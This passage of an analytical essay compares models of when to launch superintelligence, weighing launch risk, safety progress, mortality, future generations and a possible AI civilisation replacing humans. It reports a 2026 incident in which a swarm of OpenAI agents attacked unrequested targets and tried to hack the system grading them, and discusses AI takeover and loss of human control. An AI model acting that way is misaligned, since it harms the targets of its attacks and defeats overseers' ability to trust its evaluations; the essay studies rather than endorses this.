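| Now | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 10 years | 10% | none | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
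| In 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same three pause lengths recur because of the phase lengths Bostrom chose. His full table has 44 cases in which a pause is worthwhile, and in 32 of them the best pause ends exactly when progress slows down, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years.

This follows from the break-even formula, under which people should accept more risk when safety progress is slower. Leaving out risk aversion, the break-even risk is about 3% when progress cuts the risk by 70% a year, 12% at 25% a year, 37% at 5% a year and 53% at 2% a year. Suppose AGI exists now and a launch today carries a 50% risk. After 1.3 years the risk is about 26%, which is far above the 12% break-even level while the risk is still falling by 25% a year. Once progress slows to 5% a year, the break-even level is 37%, so the best choice is to launch.

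The brief pause in this model therefore ends because safety work has slowed, which doesn't mean the system has become safe. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, but he doesn't measure the rates or lengths of the phases. If the fast phase lasted three years, the pauses would often be longer, and if it never came, there would be less reason to wait for AGI before doing the safety work.

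### Getting to AGI sooner

In the table above, the date when AGI arrives is fixed. Bostrom thinks that date depends largely on how hard AGI is to build and on competition between developers, and that a pause afterward may be more a matter of choice. He also calculated what people should do if they could speed up AGI and then choose how long to pause.

People choosing when to build AGI for the sake of those alive today should often hurry. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, safety progress until then is 10% a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If people can't change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for a year after AGI arrives and launch about 11 years from now, at a risk of about 10%. If they can bring AGI forward, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 4.1 years, and then launch at a risk of about 20%.

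So people accept roughly twice the risk to launch seven years earlier. At Bostrom's mortality rate, nearly 1 in 6 people now alive would die in those seven years. He points out that another advantage of hurrying is that people reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

In the model, hurrying to build AGI is a good idea only if the people who do it can be trusted to pause before launching it. If they launched it straight away, the risk would be 50%. If they neither hurried nor paused, the risk would be about 17%, because ten years of safety work would have been done before AGI arrived.

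The model also leaves out some ways in which hurrying could be dangerous. In the model, the only downside of reaching AGI faster is losing the safety work that people would have done in the skipped years. It also assumes that rushing doesn't make the system itself any worse, and that a system that has been built but not launched can't kill anyone. These assumptions favor a plan to build AGI early and wait four years to launch it.

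Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous around the time AGI arrives, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. He thinks this is more likely than a sudden improvement in health, since new medicines need long trials and take years to reach most people. If AGI exists now, a launch today has an 80% risk and the ordinary rate of progress is 5%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the best pause would fall to 2.6 years.

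If the death rate instead fell to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or 33.8 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would therefore be a strong reason to wait. Confidence that a cure is coming might be enough. In his example, people are confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

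### Testing before the launch

In all of these models, people know the launch risk and how fast it is falling. In practice they would have to find out, and one reason to pause is that they might learn more about the risk. Bostrom's last model is about this.

The risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work reduces it as before. Each time the work has cut the risk by another 20%, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, people update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

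The tests are good at telling terrible systems from decent ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50% to about 82%. But if the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, passing raises that chance only to about 53%. There are also only two tests in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives.

If AGI exists now and the ordinary rate of progress is 5%, the best policy leads to a launch after an average of 1.4 years when the system's true risk starts at 1%, and 8.9 years when it starts at 99%. Even at 1%, the average delay is more than a year because people don't yet know that the risk is so low.

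To measure what the tests add, Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed pause for people who have the same uncertainty and no tests:

| AGI arrives | Ordinary rate of progress | Average launch without tests | Average launch with tests | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
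| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Tests don't always lead to a later or safer launch. In the second row, people launch two years earlier on average and accept a slightly higher risk, because good test results let them avoid waiting years for a system that was fine. The gains are small, at most about 3.6% by the model's measure of expected value. Bostrom attributes this to how rare and weak he made the tests. Researchers might also learn from real tests what to fix, which the model leaves out. He also says tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to stop the launch after a bad result.

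### Fast to AGI, slow to launch

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then be prepared to slow down before deploying it widely, when a short pause could do the most good. He calls this one possible summary of his results and says the models alone don't support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date the way he assumes in the models, and he thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

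His models give long waits when the risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor negligible. Even at a 50% risk, the models with steady 10% progress give waits of about 7 to 11 years. The advice to pause for only months or a few years comes mainly from the later models, where most of the progress happens soon after AGI arrives.

Someone who thinks the launch risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year should launch immediately in every steady-progress model in the table of waits, while someone who thinks it is 80% should wait more than a decade. They can disagree this much even if they both agree with Bostrom about the value of a long life and how much to discount the future.

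### Outcomes worse than death

In all of these calculations, death is the worst possible outcome. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post objected that superintelligence could make life much worse than death. The main example was a future in which powerful people use obedient AI to rule over everyone else forever.

Another commenter replied that rulers with machines that do everything better than people would have no economic reason to enslave anyone. Others answered that some people enjoy dominating others, and that a few cruel people with unlimited power could be enough to cause such outcomes. One commenter thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded these outcomes because he sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, like simulations and aliens. Another replied that fates worse than death happen every day, and that medicine good enough to keep people healthy for centuries could also keep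 them suffering for centuries. This seems right, since it is odd to include 1,400 years of good life in the model but rule out 1,400 years of bad life as too exotic.

Bostrom's formula can be extended to include outcomes worse than death. Suppose every failed launch, instead of killing people, gave them a life as bad as a successful launch is good. The go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to about 49%, and the break-even risk with 10% progress would fall from 18.6% to 9.3%. People already waiting would need to wait another 6.6 years. If only 1 in 10 failed launches ended that way and the rest killed everyone, the break-even risk would fall only slightly, to about 17%. The objection therefore matters a great deal if such outcomes make up a large share of failures or are many times worse than success is good.

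On the other hand, superintelligence that doesn't share human goals might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that his launch risk is the risk of extinction, or more generally the expected share of people who die, so the acceptable chance of AI having the wrong goals may be higher than his figures.

The extended formula also misses a problem raised by the commenter's example. It assumes that safety work makes the bad outcomes less likely, but learning to make AI do what its owners want wouldn't stop the owners from wanting terrible things. If waiting didn't change the chance of such a future, that chance would be no reason to wait, and it would have the same effect as a smaller benefit from a successful launch. If such a future were as bad as success is good, a fixed 20% chance of it would lower the break-even risk with 10% progress only from 18.6% to 18.3%, while at a fixed chance of about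 49%, launching would not be worthwhile at any date. But if people could use the time to make sure that nobody ends up with that much power, the chance would fall as they waited, and it would be a reason for delay like any other launch risk.

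## Timing when future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out future generations, who also count on an impersonal view. If humanity could last for millions of years, almost everyone with a stake in an AI launch has yet to be born.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent case for hurrying. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars, which now goes unused, to support people with good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people could also exist as computer simulations, the figure would be about 10^29.

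Bostrom concluded that someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though they seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Humanity might never settle the stars at all, and he considered this more important than a delay because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it can achieve. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

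This figure comes from assuming that humanity's future would last a billion years and that every year would be worth the same. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of that future. Raising the chance of having it by one percentage point gains at least 1% of it, so the two are about equal. If the future lasted longer, the same cut in risk would be worth a longer delay. The number of people around each star makes no difference, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally.

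On these numbers, a year of safety work that cuts the launch risk from 20% to 18% gains more than a 20-million-year delay would lose. This doesn't justify waiting millions of years, because safety work would eventually have little risk left to remove. If the risk kept falling by 10% a year, it would be about 1 in 100 million after 160 years, and each further year of waiting would lose more than it gained. If the future lasted a million years instead of a billion, the best wait would be about 94 years, and the risk at launch would be about 1 in 100,000.

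A longer future justifies a longer wait when the question is when to launch AI. If the question is instead whether to launch it at all, a larger benefit justifies taking a larger risk, so people can use the same enormous future to argue for launching and for waiting.

### What an earlier start adds

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height is the value humanity has in a given year, for example the total happiness of everyone alive minus their suffering, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by a year moves the curve a year to the left. Whether this increases the area depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

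If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the level people would have reached by the end. The gain is the difference in value between those two years. But if the end date depends on progress, for example because people will one day invent something that destroys them soon afterwards, faster progress also brings the end forward, and the only lasting effect is the loss of a year at today's level. Ord's shorter Forethought essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

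Ord says he doesn't know which kind of end is more likely, and he isn't arguing that progress is bad. As a rough test from his formulas, if the final years would be ten times as good as this one, bringing progress forward is worthwhile on average when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%.

A failed launch is an example of humanity ending because of progress. If launching would kill everyone whenever it happened, delaying it by a year would give everyone another year of life. If launching would succeed whenever it happened, a year's delay would cost one very good year at the end of humanity's future. The size of the effect does not depend on the length of that future in either case.

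Reducing the launch risk, by contrast, raises the chance of having the whole future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% makes the future 1.25% more valuable on average, whether it would last a million years or a billion. Ord estimates that if humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical species, then getting everything one year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

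Ord's comparison probably overstates how much would be lost by delaying AI, since he imagines shifting the timing of every kind of progress at once. People could delay superintelligence while medicine, science and government went on improving. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress". He is open to the case for it, but that case is separate from the case for faster progress in general.

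All of this assumes no time discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future counts for about 33 years of full value, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years. Ord rejects this kind of discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. He also cites a 2003 study by Frederick, which found that people choosing between benefits for others, such as future generations, are roughly indifferent to when those benefits arrive. Someone can consistently discount their own later years without discounting other people's.

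### Other things that could end humanity

If nothing else could go wrong in the meantime, it would be best on an impersonal view to wait until superintelligence was almost perfectly safe to launch. The main reason not to wait that long is that another catastrophe, which superintelligence might have prevented, could destroy humanity first.

Suppose that, before the launch, something other than AI has a yearly probability λ of destroying humanity, and that a successful launch removes this danger. As before, p is the launch risk, which falls at a rate r. The chance that humanity survives to the launch date t and also survives the launch is:

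P(t) = e^(−λ·t) · (1 − p(t))

Another year of waiting makes the launch safer by about r·p. It also brings a probability λ of losing a future that would have gone well with a probability of 1 − p. Waiting is better as long as r·p is greater than λ·(1 − p), so the break-even risk is:

p* = λ / (λ + r)

This is almost the same as the formula for people alive today, with the yearly risk of extinction in place of background mortality. Humanity is much less likely to go extinct in any given year than an individual is to die, so it should wait until AI is much safer.

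| Danger while waiting | Yearly probability | Break-even risk if safety improves 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | Best wait from a 20% risk, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a person now alive (Bostrom's 2026 rate) | 2.5% | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 8 months |
| Extinction | 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% | 8 years |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.94% | 0.14% | 29 years |
| Extinction | 0.003% | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 62 years |

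Suppose two people agree that the launch risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Someone who counts only people now alive should want to launch today, while someone who counts everyone who might ever live should want to wait about 16 years.

The formula ignores everything that happens before the launch, which is reasonable if the future afterwards is enormous. But when safety work achieves nothing, the formula gives a strange break-even risk of 100%, because other dangers will eventually destroy humanity and any chance of a safe launch is better than none. People who also value the centuries humanity might have before its destruction would accept less risk.

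Someone who cares mainly about their own country would also choose a different time to launch AI. A government that fears a nuclear attack might think its country has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, even if the risk to humanity is only 0.1%. If safety work cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, that government would launch AI when the risk fell to 8.7%, about nine times the level at which launching would be best for humanity as a whole.

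### Asteroids and engineered pandemics

McAleese (2022) tries to estimate these other dangers in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using figures from Ord's *The Precipice*. He separates risks that build up over time from risks that come with a particular event. The risk from asteroids and nuclear war builds up, because each year brings another small chance of disaster. Launching superintelligence is a single dangerous event, after which the risk stops rising, either because everyone is dead or because the AI can protect people.

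The risks that build up over time are small. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 a century from all natural causes, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding natural pandemics brings the total to around 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would cut the risk from launching superintelligence by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times that yearly total. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

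His figure of one percentage point a year is a guess. He assumed that a launch in 2022 would have had a 50% risk, and that researchers making steady progress would take about 50 years to solve the problem. He describes both numbers as very uncertain, but argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because the risks he compares differ by far more than that. That argument holds for asteroids, but less so for new technologies.

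Ord's book estimates the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to the book's 10% for AI. McAleese considers these non-AI risks the strongest argument for getting superintelligence sooner. He concludes that delay will tend to reduce the total risk if AI is the greater danger and increase it if the other dangers are greater.

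But the case for waiting also depends on how fast the launch risk is falling. An 8% risk from the other dangers, spread evenly over a century, is a little under 0.1% a year. McAleese's launch risk falls by one point a year, which is more than ten times as much. At his starting risk of 50%, the other dangers would have to reach 2% a year before launching immediately was better than waiting. The threshold is 2% rather than 1% because half of the futures those dangers could destroy would have ended at the launch anyway.

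The other dangers may not be spread evenly over time, though. Suppose that in ten years anyone will be able to engineer a pandemic, and that humanity has an 8% chance of not surviving this unless superintelligence has already arrived to protect it. Launching superintelligence before then, at a 20% risk, gives an 80% chance of survival. Launching it afterwards means surviving both dangers, so waiting is better only if the launch risk falls below 13%. If progress on safety cuts that risk by 10% a year, it will be 7% after ten years, and waiting is better. If progress cuts it by only 1% a year, it will still be 18%, and launching first is better.

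*Differential technological development*, an early essay on this trade-off, came out closer to the case for speed. It used a simple model based on a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce people's overall exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time exposed to other dangers. That reduction depends on the world surviving AI's own dangers, and a 2008 survey is weak evidence about the risks of a technology that barely existed then.

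People can also make waiting safer. McAleese favours slowing down the most dangerous new technologies together and speeding up protective work such as pandemic defences. If engineered pandemics arrived later too, delaying AI would no longer mean facing them without its help. He admits that this would take a lot of international cooperation. He also expects the gains from safety research to shrink over time, so even someone who cares about the distant future would eventually want to launch AI.

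### If the future is short

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the launch. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a challenge to this assumption. If the world stays dangerous, later centuries count for less because humanity probably won't survive to see them.

If there is a 20% chance of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to last only about 450 more years, so a one-point cut in today's risk is worth a delay of four or five years. Humanity can expect to last a billion years only if the yearly risk is no more than about one in a billion. According to the post, reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if people can eliminate most of the risk and the world also improves quickly. People who believe this will happen sometimes call the present a "time of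 perils".

There is some reason to hold this belief about superintelligence, because Bostrom and others expect AI itself to make the world safer. If AI didn't, there would also be less reason to hurry. If the launch left the yearly risk of extinction unchanged and life no better, someone who cared about humanity's survival would have no reason to accept any launch risk. A dangerous future therefore reduces the value of both a safe launch and an early one.

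### Whose interests count

In 2003, Bostrom pointed out that the answer changes on a person-affecting view. If no living person will benefit from the stars, extinction would take about 40 years from each person alive, which he compared to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he thought it unjustified to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within people's lifetimes below about 1%. People with even a small chance of living for an extremely long time have a lot to lose from extinction, and from dying of old age before the breakthrough. He wrote that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should always choose safety over speed, while someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the two, as his 2026 models do.

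Bostrom explained in a footnote why a person-affecting view ignores everyone born after the launch. Any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a world that launches in 2030 would contain different people in 2100 from a world that launches in 2040. Neither choice makes any particular future person better or worse off, since that person would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. On a person-affecting view, changing who will exist gives no general moral reason to prefer either date.

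Suppose people in 1800 could have gambled humanity's survival on a cure for ageing, with the same numbers as in Bostrom's 2026 models. By the same reasoning, they should have accepted a risk of about 19% if waiting a year would have cut it by a tenth. If they had lost, no later generations would have existed. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can reply that this would have deprived nobody, because people who never exist miss nothing. Few people alive today would be happy that their ancestors had reasoned this way.

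In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom is dismayed that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He imagines Bostrom replying to critics that these are only the results of calculations, not his recommendations, and calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks researchers are responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to postpone. This is a fair complaint about how policymakers might use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

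Haggstrom also argues that Bostrom's paper misdescribes what living people want. Bostrom concludes that people's care for one another mostly cancels out. Haggstrom replies that he cares about future generations, who don't appear in the calculation.

On a person-affecting view, the break-even risk still depends on how much people now alive care about humanity surviving after them, since that is one of their interests. Suppose the average person cared as much about this as about their own 1,400-year life. With safety progress of 10% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the break-even risk would fall from about 19% to about 11%. If they cared ten times as much about humanity's survival, it would fall to about 3%.

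Haggstrom expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question was mad. Many people probably would, but he offers no survey. He also asks only whether to take the gamble, not when, because he doesn't mention the option of having the same long life later at a lower risk. Someone might turn down any gamble in 2030 and still not want to wait until 2070.

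He also objects to results in which launching immediately is best despite a 95% risk, though Bostrom's basic timing model gives such a result only if safety work achieves nothing.

Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since that would amount to a ban. Voters could weigh their own lives against humanity's future however they liked. But future generations would have no votes, so a majority could still choose a launch that was much too early from an impersonal point of view. Older voters would have the most to gain from such a launch.

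### If AI outlived humanity

Some people who count future generations still oppose delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would destroy everything that life might have achieved, but AI that killed humans or took control from them could build a civilisation of its own. If AI systems can have experiences or preferences that matter morally, that civilisation might settle the stars and contain as much value as a human one. AI is also intelligent life that began on Earth, so if it replaced humans, that might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2003 definition.

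People who make this argument agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed, but deny that it would waste the rest of the future. Utilitarians usually think that a being's species makes no moral difference, so they would need some other reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. Without such a reason, the main loss from a failed launch is the lives of people now alive, and their interests should determine the launch date. If a ten-year pause halved a 2% risk of a failed launch, it would save about 80 million of today's people on average, but more than 600 million would die during the pause. On this view the pause is a mistake, though a much higher risk could still justify one.

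They also point out that every generation dies and leaves the world to successors with different values. Someone who accepts this but would sacrifice many living people to keep humans in charge may care more about the species than its members, a little like a nationalist who puts the nation above its citizens. In their thought experiment, everyone alive could either have 100 wonderful years and die peacefully, leaving Earth to conscious aliens, or have two miserable years and die painfully, followed by a new population of humans. Most people would probably choose the 100 years, even though humanity would end.

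The thought experiment suggests that people don't value the survival of the species above everything else. But the alternative in it is misery and death for everyone, while the alternative to launching superintelligence now is usually some more years of ordinary life and then a safer launch. So a person could choose the aliens and still want to delay the launch.

One reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems will be conscious, and a civilisation of machines that felt nothing might have no value at all. Many people who worry about AI accept functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If they are right, AI could well be conscious. Bostrom's 2026 paper explicitly sets aside the moral status of digital minds.

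Another reply is that people's children share most of their values, because they share their genes and upbringing, while AI might have quite different ones. Defenders of the argument answer that developers train AI on human writing, so its goals won't be random. They add that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than a human one, and that people have no good grounds for assuming either. Some critics think this comparison is irrelevant, because they value a future with humans in it as they value their friends, and don't believe that an impartial point of view obliges them to stop. They also think people have obligations to the next generation that they don't have to machines, since they inherited the world from earlier generations on the understanding that they would pass it on.

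How much this matters for timing depends on how valuable an AI civilisation would be compared with a human one. In Bostrom's calculation with a billion-year future, cutting risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years. If an AI civilisation would be half as valuable as a human one, the same cut is worth a delay of 5 million years, and if it would be 90% as valuable, 1 million. The cut would be worth a delay of only ten years if the AI civilisation were 99.9999% as valuable.

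The argument has more effect when other dangers are included. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending everything each year and safety improves by 10% a year, the break-even launch risk is 0.94% when an AI civilisation would be worthless, 1.9% when it would be half as valuable as a human one, and 9.4% when it would be 90% as valuable. In the last case, an AI takeover would be far less bad than an engineered pandemic that left no humans or machines to carry on.

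The argument for leaving the decision to the interests of living people therefore works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. Its defenders can say that impartial ignorance implies this. But if people thought an AI civilisation would probably be even slightly better, the same reasoning would favour hurrying towards a takeover for the sake of the distant future, whatever happened to people now alive. Most people who make the argument would not want that, because they care about living people for their own sake.

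## How much risk a year of waiting removes

The best launch date depends on how fast waiting makes a launch safer, whether one counts only people alive today or future generations too. In Bostrom's formula for people alive today, this rate matters far more than how long they would live after the launch.

Nobody knows how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Bostrom tried a wide range of values, and McAleese's figure was a guess. The economist Li Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

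It is easier to work out how fast safety would have to improve for waiting to be worthwhile. These minimum rates follow from the two break-even formulas, for people alive today and for humanity's survival:

| Launch risk today | Minimum rate, counting only people now alive | Minimum rate, counting future generations, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year |
|---|---|---|
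| 5% | 37% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 20% | 9.2% a year | 0.4% a year |
| 50% | 2.3% a year | 0.1% a year |
| 80% | 0.5% a year | 0.03% a year |

Someone who counts future generations hardly needs to measure how much risk a year of waiting removes, because at a launch risk of 20% they should wait if a year of safety work removes even 0.4% of that risk. For someone who counts only living people, the answer could easily go either way, because a year of safety work could plausibly remove more or less than 9% of the risk.

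### What would count as a measurement

To measure the rate, researchers would have to change only the amount of safety work done on an AI system. They could count how often a model does something dangerous in realistic tests, spend six months improving its training and safeguards, and count again. They would then have to repeat this on a stronger model to see how much of the improvement carried over, because the system that people eventually launch will be stronger than any available to study now.

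In the comments on Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), one reader proposed a small experiment of this kind, in which researchers would train a model to betray others in a game and then see how much further training it took to remove the behaviour. Another reader doubted that anyone could check the result, because researchers using current methods couldn't reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in the settings it was trained in.

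Reductions in rare failures are also hard to measure. If a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, researchers would need roughly 750,000 runs before the safety work and another 750,000 after it to distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. Someone would still have to judge what the results mean for the risk of extinction. Halving the number of dangerous actions in tests might halve the launch risk, or it might not reduce it at all if the tests never provoke the fatal failure.

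### How much evidence to ask for

Some opponents of a pause say they could change their minds if it removed enough risk. On one version of this view, delaying AI by five years would not be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, but a cut of 10 points would be a strong reason to pause. People who hold this view find a cut that large implausible, while some supporters of a pause reply that five years would cut the risk by at least that much.

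Neither side has measured its number, but the two are useful because the break-even point for people alive today lies between them. Nearly 4% of living people would die during a five-year delay, so the delay would have to remove roughly 4 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile for them. Removing 10 points in five years would require cutting the remaining risk by about 4% a year from a starting risk of 50%, or 13% a year from a starting risk of 20%. Someone who thinks the launch risk is 5% can't expect any delay to remove 10 points.

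People also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Belrose puts the burden on those who want a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Belrose's essay answered that AI is a special case because most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. The commenter is right about that, but it shows only that AI may be dangerous, and a pause is worthwhile only if the danger decreases during it.

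### Research that needs something to study

Belrose's main objection is that safety research depends on trying ideas on real systems, seeing what goes wrong, and correcting it. When she wrote, GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model, and she thought developers could already control it fairly well. A pause then would have left researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

She also thinks that safety research and research on making AI more capable are almost inseparable. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them both safer and more useful. If most safety research is like this, halting work on capabilities would halt much of the safety work too.

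Belrose's evidence comes from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. She says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a leader in theoretical safety research, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She expects a pause to have a similar effect, because plausible but false ideas would become accepted when nobody could test them.

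This history suggests that safety research goes slowly when researchers have nothing like the eventual system to study. It is weaker evidence about a pause today, because researchers before 2020 were still waiting for the first useful models. During a pause, researchers would have the models of 2026 and more time to study them.

Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023. He thinks the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes current models are good enough to learn from.

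If safety research works best on systems close to the dangerous ones, the best time to pause is shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Grace's 2022 list of objections to slowing AI included the idea that developers should perhaps get as close to dangerous AI as they can, then stop and do the safety work. To do this, developers would need to know how close they are.

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In 2023, Belrose thought the evidence from language models suggested that good behaviour in training would carry over well to new situations. The 2026 incident is evidence against that view, and it gave researchers a real failure to study.

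The attack doesn't show how much another year would help. Three years of safety research after GPT-4 did not prevent it, which might mean that the research is slow. But the models also became much more capable in those years, so the attack could reflect slow progress on safety, fast progress on capabilities, or both.

### What Amodei wants the time for

Amodei's September essay calls for slower progress instead of a halt. Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He changed his mind about speed because AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, as it increasingly helps to build its successors, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents showed what could go wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

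According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants companies to use the time to run their operations more reliably, align their models with human values, test them more thoroughly, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

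- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles.
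- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and by late November it had begun working with the evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

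Evaluators who see several generations of models from the inside could make measurements that nobody has made yet, provided they record failures the same way each time. So far the arrangement is in place, but there are no results.

Amodei expects that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say by how much. Cutting a 50% risk to 10% in two years would require reducing the remaining risk by about 55% each year. Lifland doubts that people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if companies use AI to speed up the research, and calls their plans for using AI this way nebulous.

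Two people could agree on how fast waiting reduces the risk and still disagree about how long to wait, if they want to reach different levels of risk. If the risk halves every year, it falls from 50% to 12.5% in two years but takes nearly six years to reach 1%. If it falls by 10% a year, reaching 1% takes 37 years. Amodei has written that the right choices can make the risks very small. That is much harder to do in two years than reducing them by a large amount.

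Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei has to believe careful work makes the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set a good example. That is a reason to discount Amodei's confidence, though it doesn't show he is wrong.

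Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model shows that a leading company will sometimes take extra time, though the case is small. We can't tell how much risk the delay removed unless Anthropic reports how similar models behaved before and after the work done in that time. The next model didn't exist during the delay, so the benefit also depends on how well lessons from current models carry over to it.

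### A month of learning against a month of danger

Gan's model covers a company's progress from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. Other estimates are much lower, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%.

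The company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The danger in any month is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S)

F is the current model's capability. The first term in the brackets, h(F), is the danger from having that model in use for a month. The second is the danger from moving to a stronger model, and it grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves the danger from every later model.

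During a pause the company builds nothing stronger, but the current model stays in use. Bostrom assumed that a system people had built but not launched couldn't kill anyone, whereas in Gan's model waiting has a danger of its own. A short pause lowers the total risk if:

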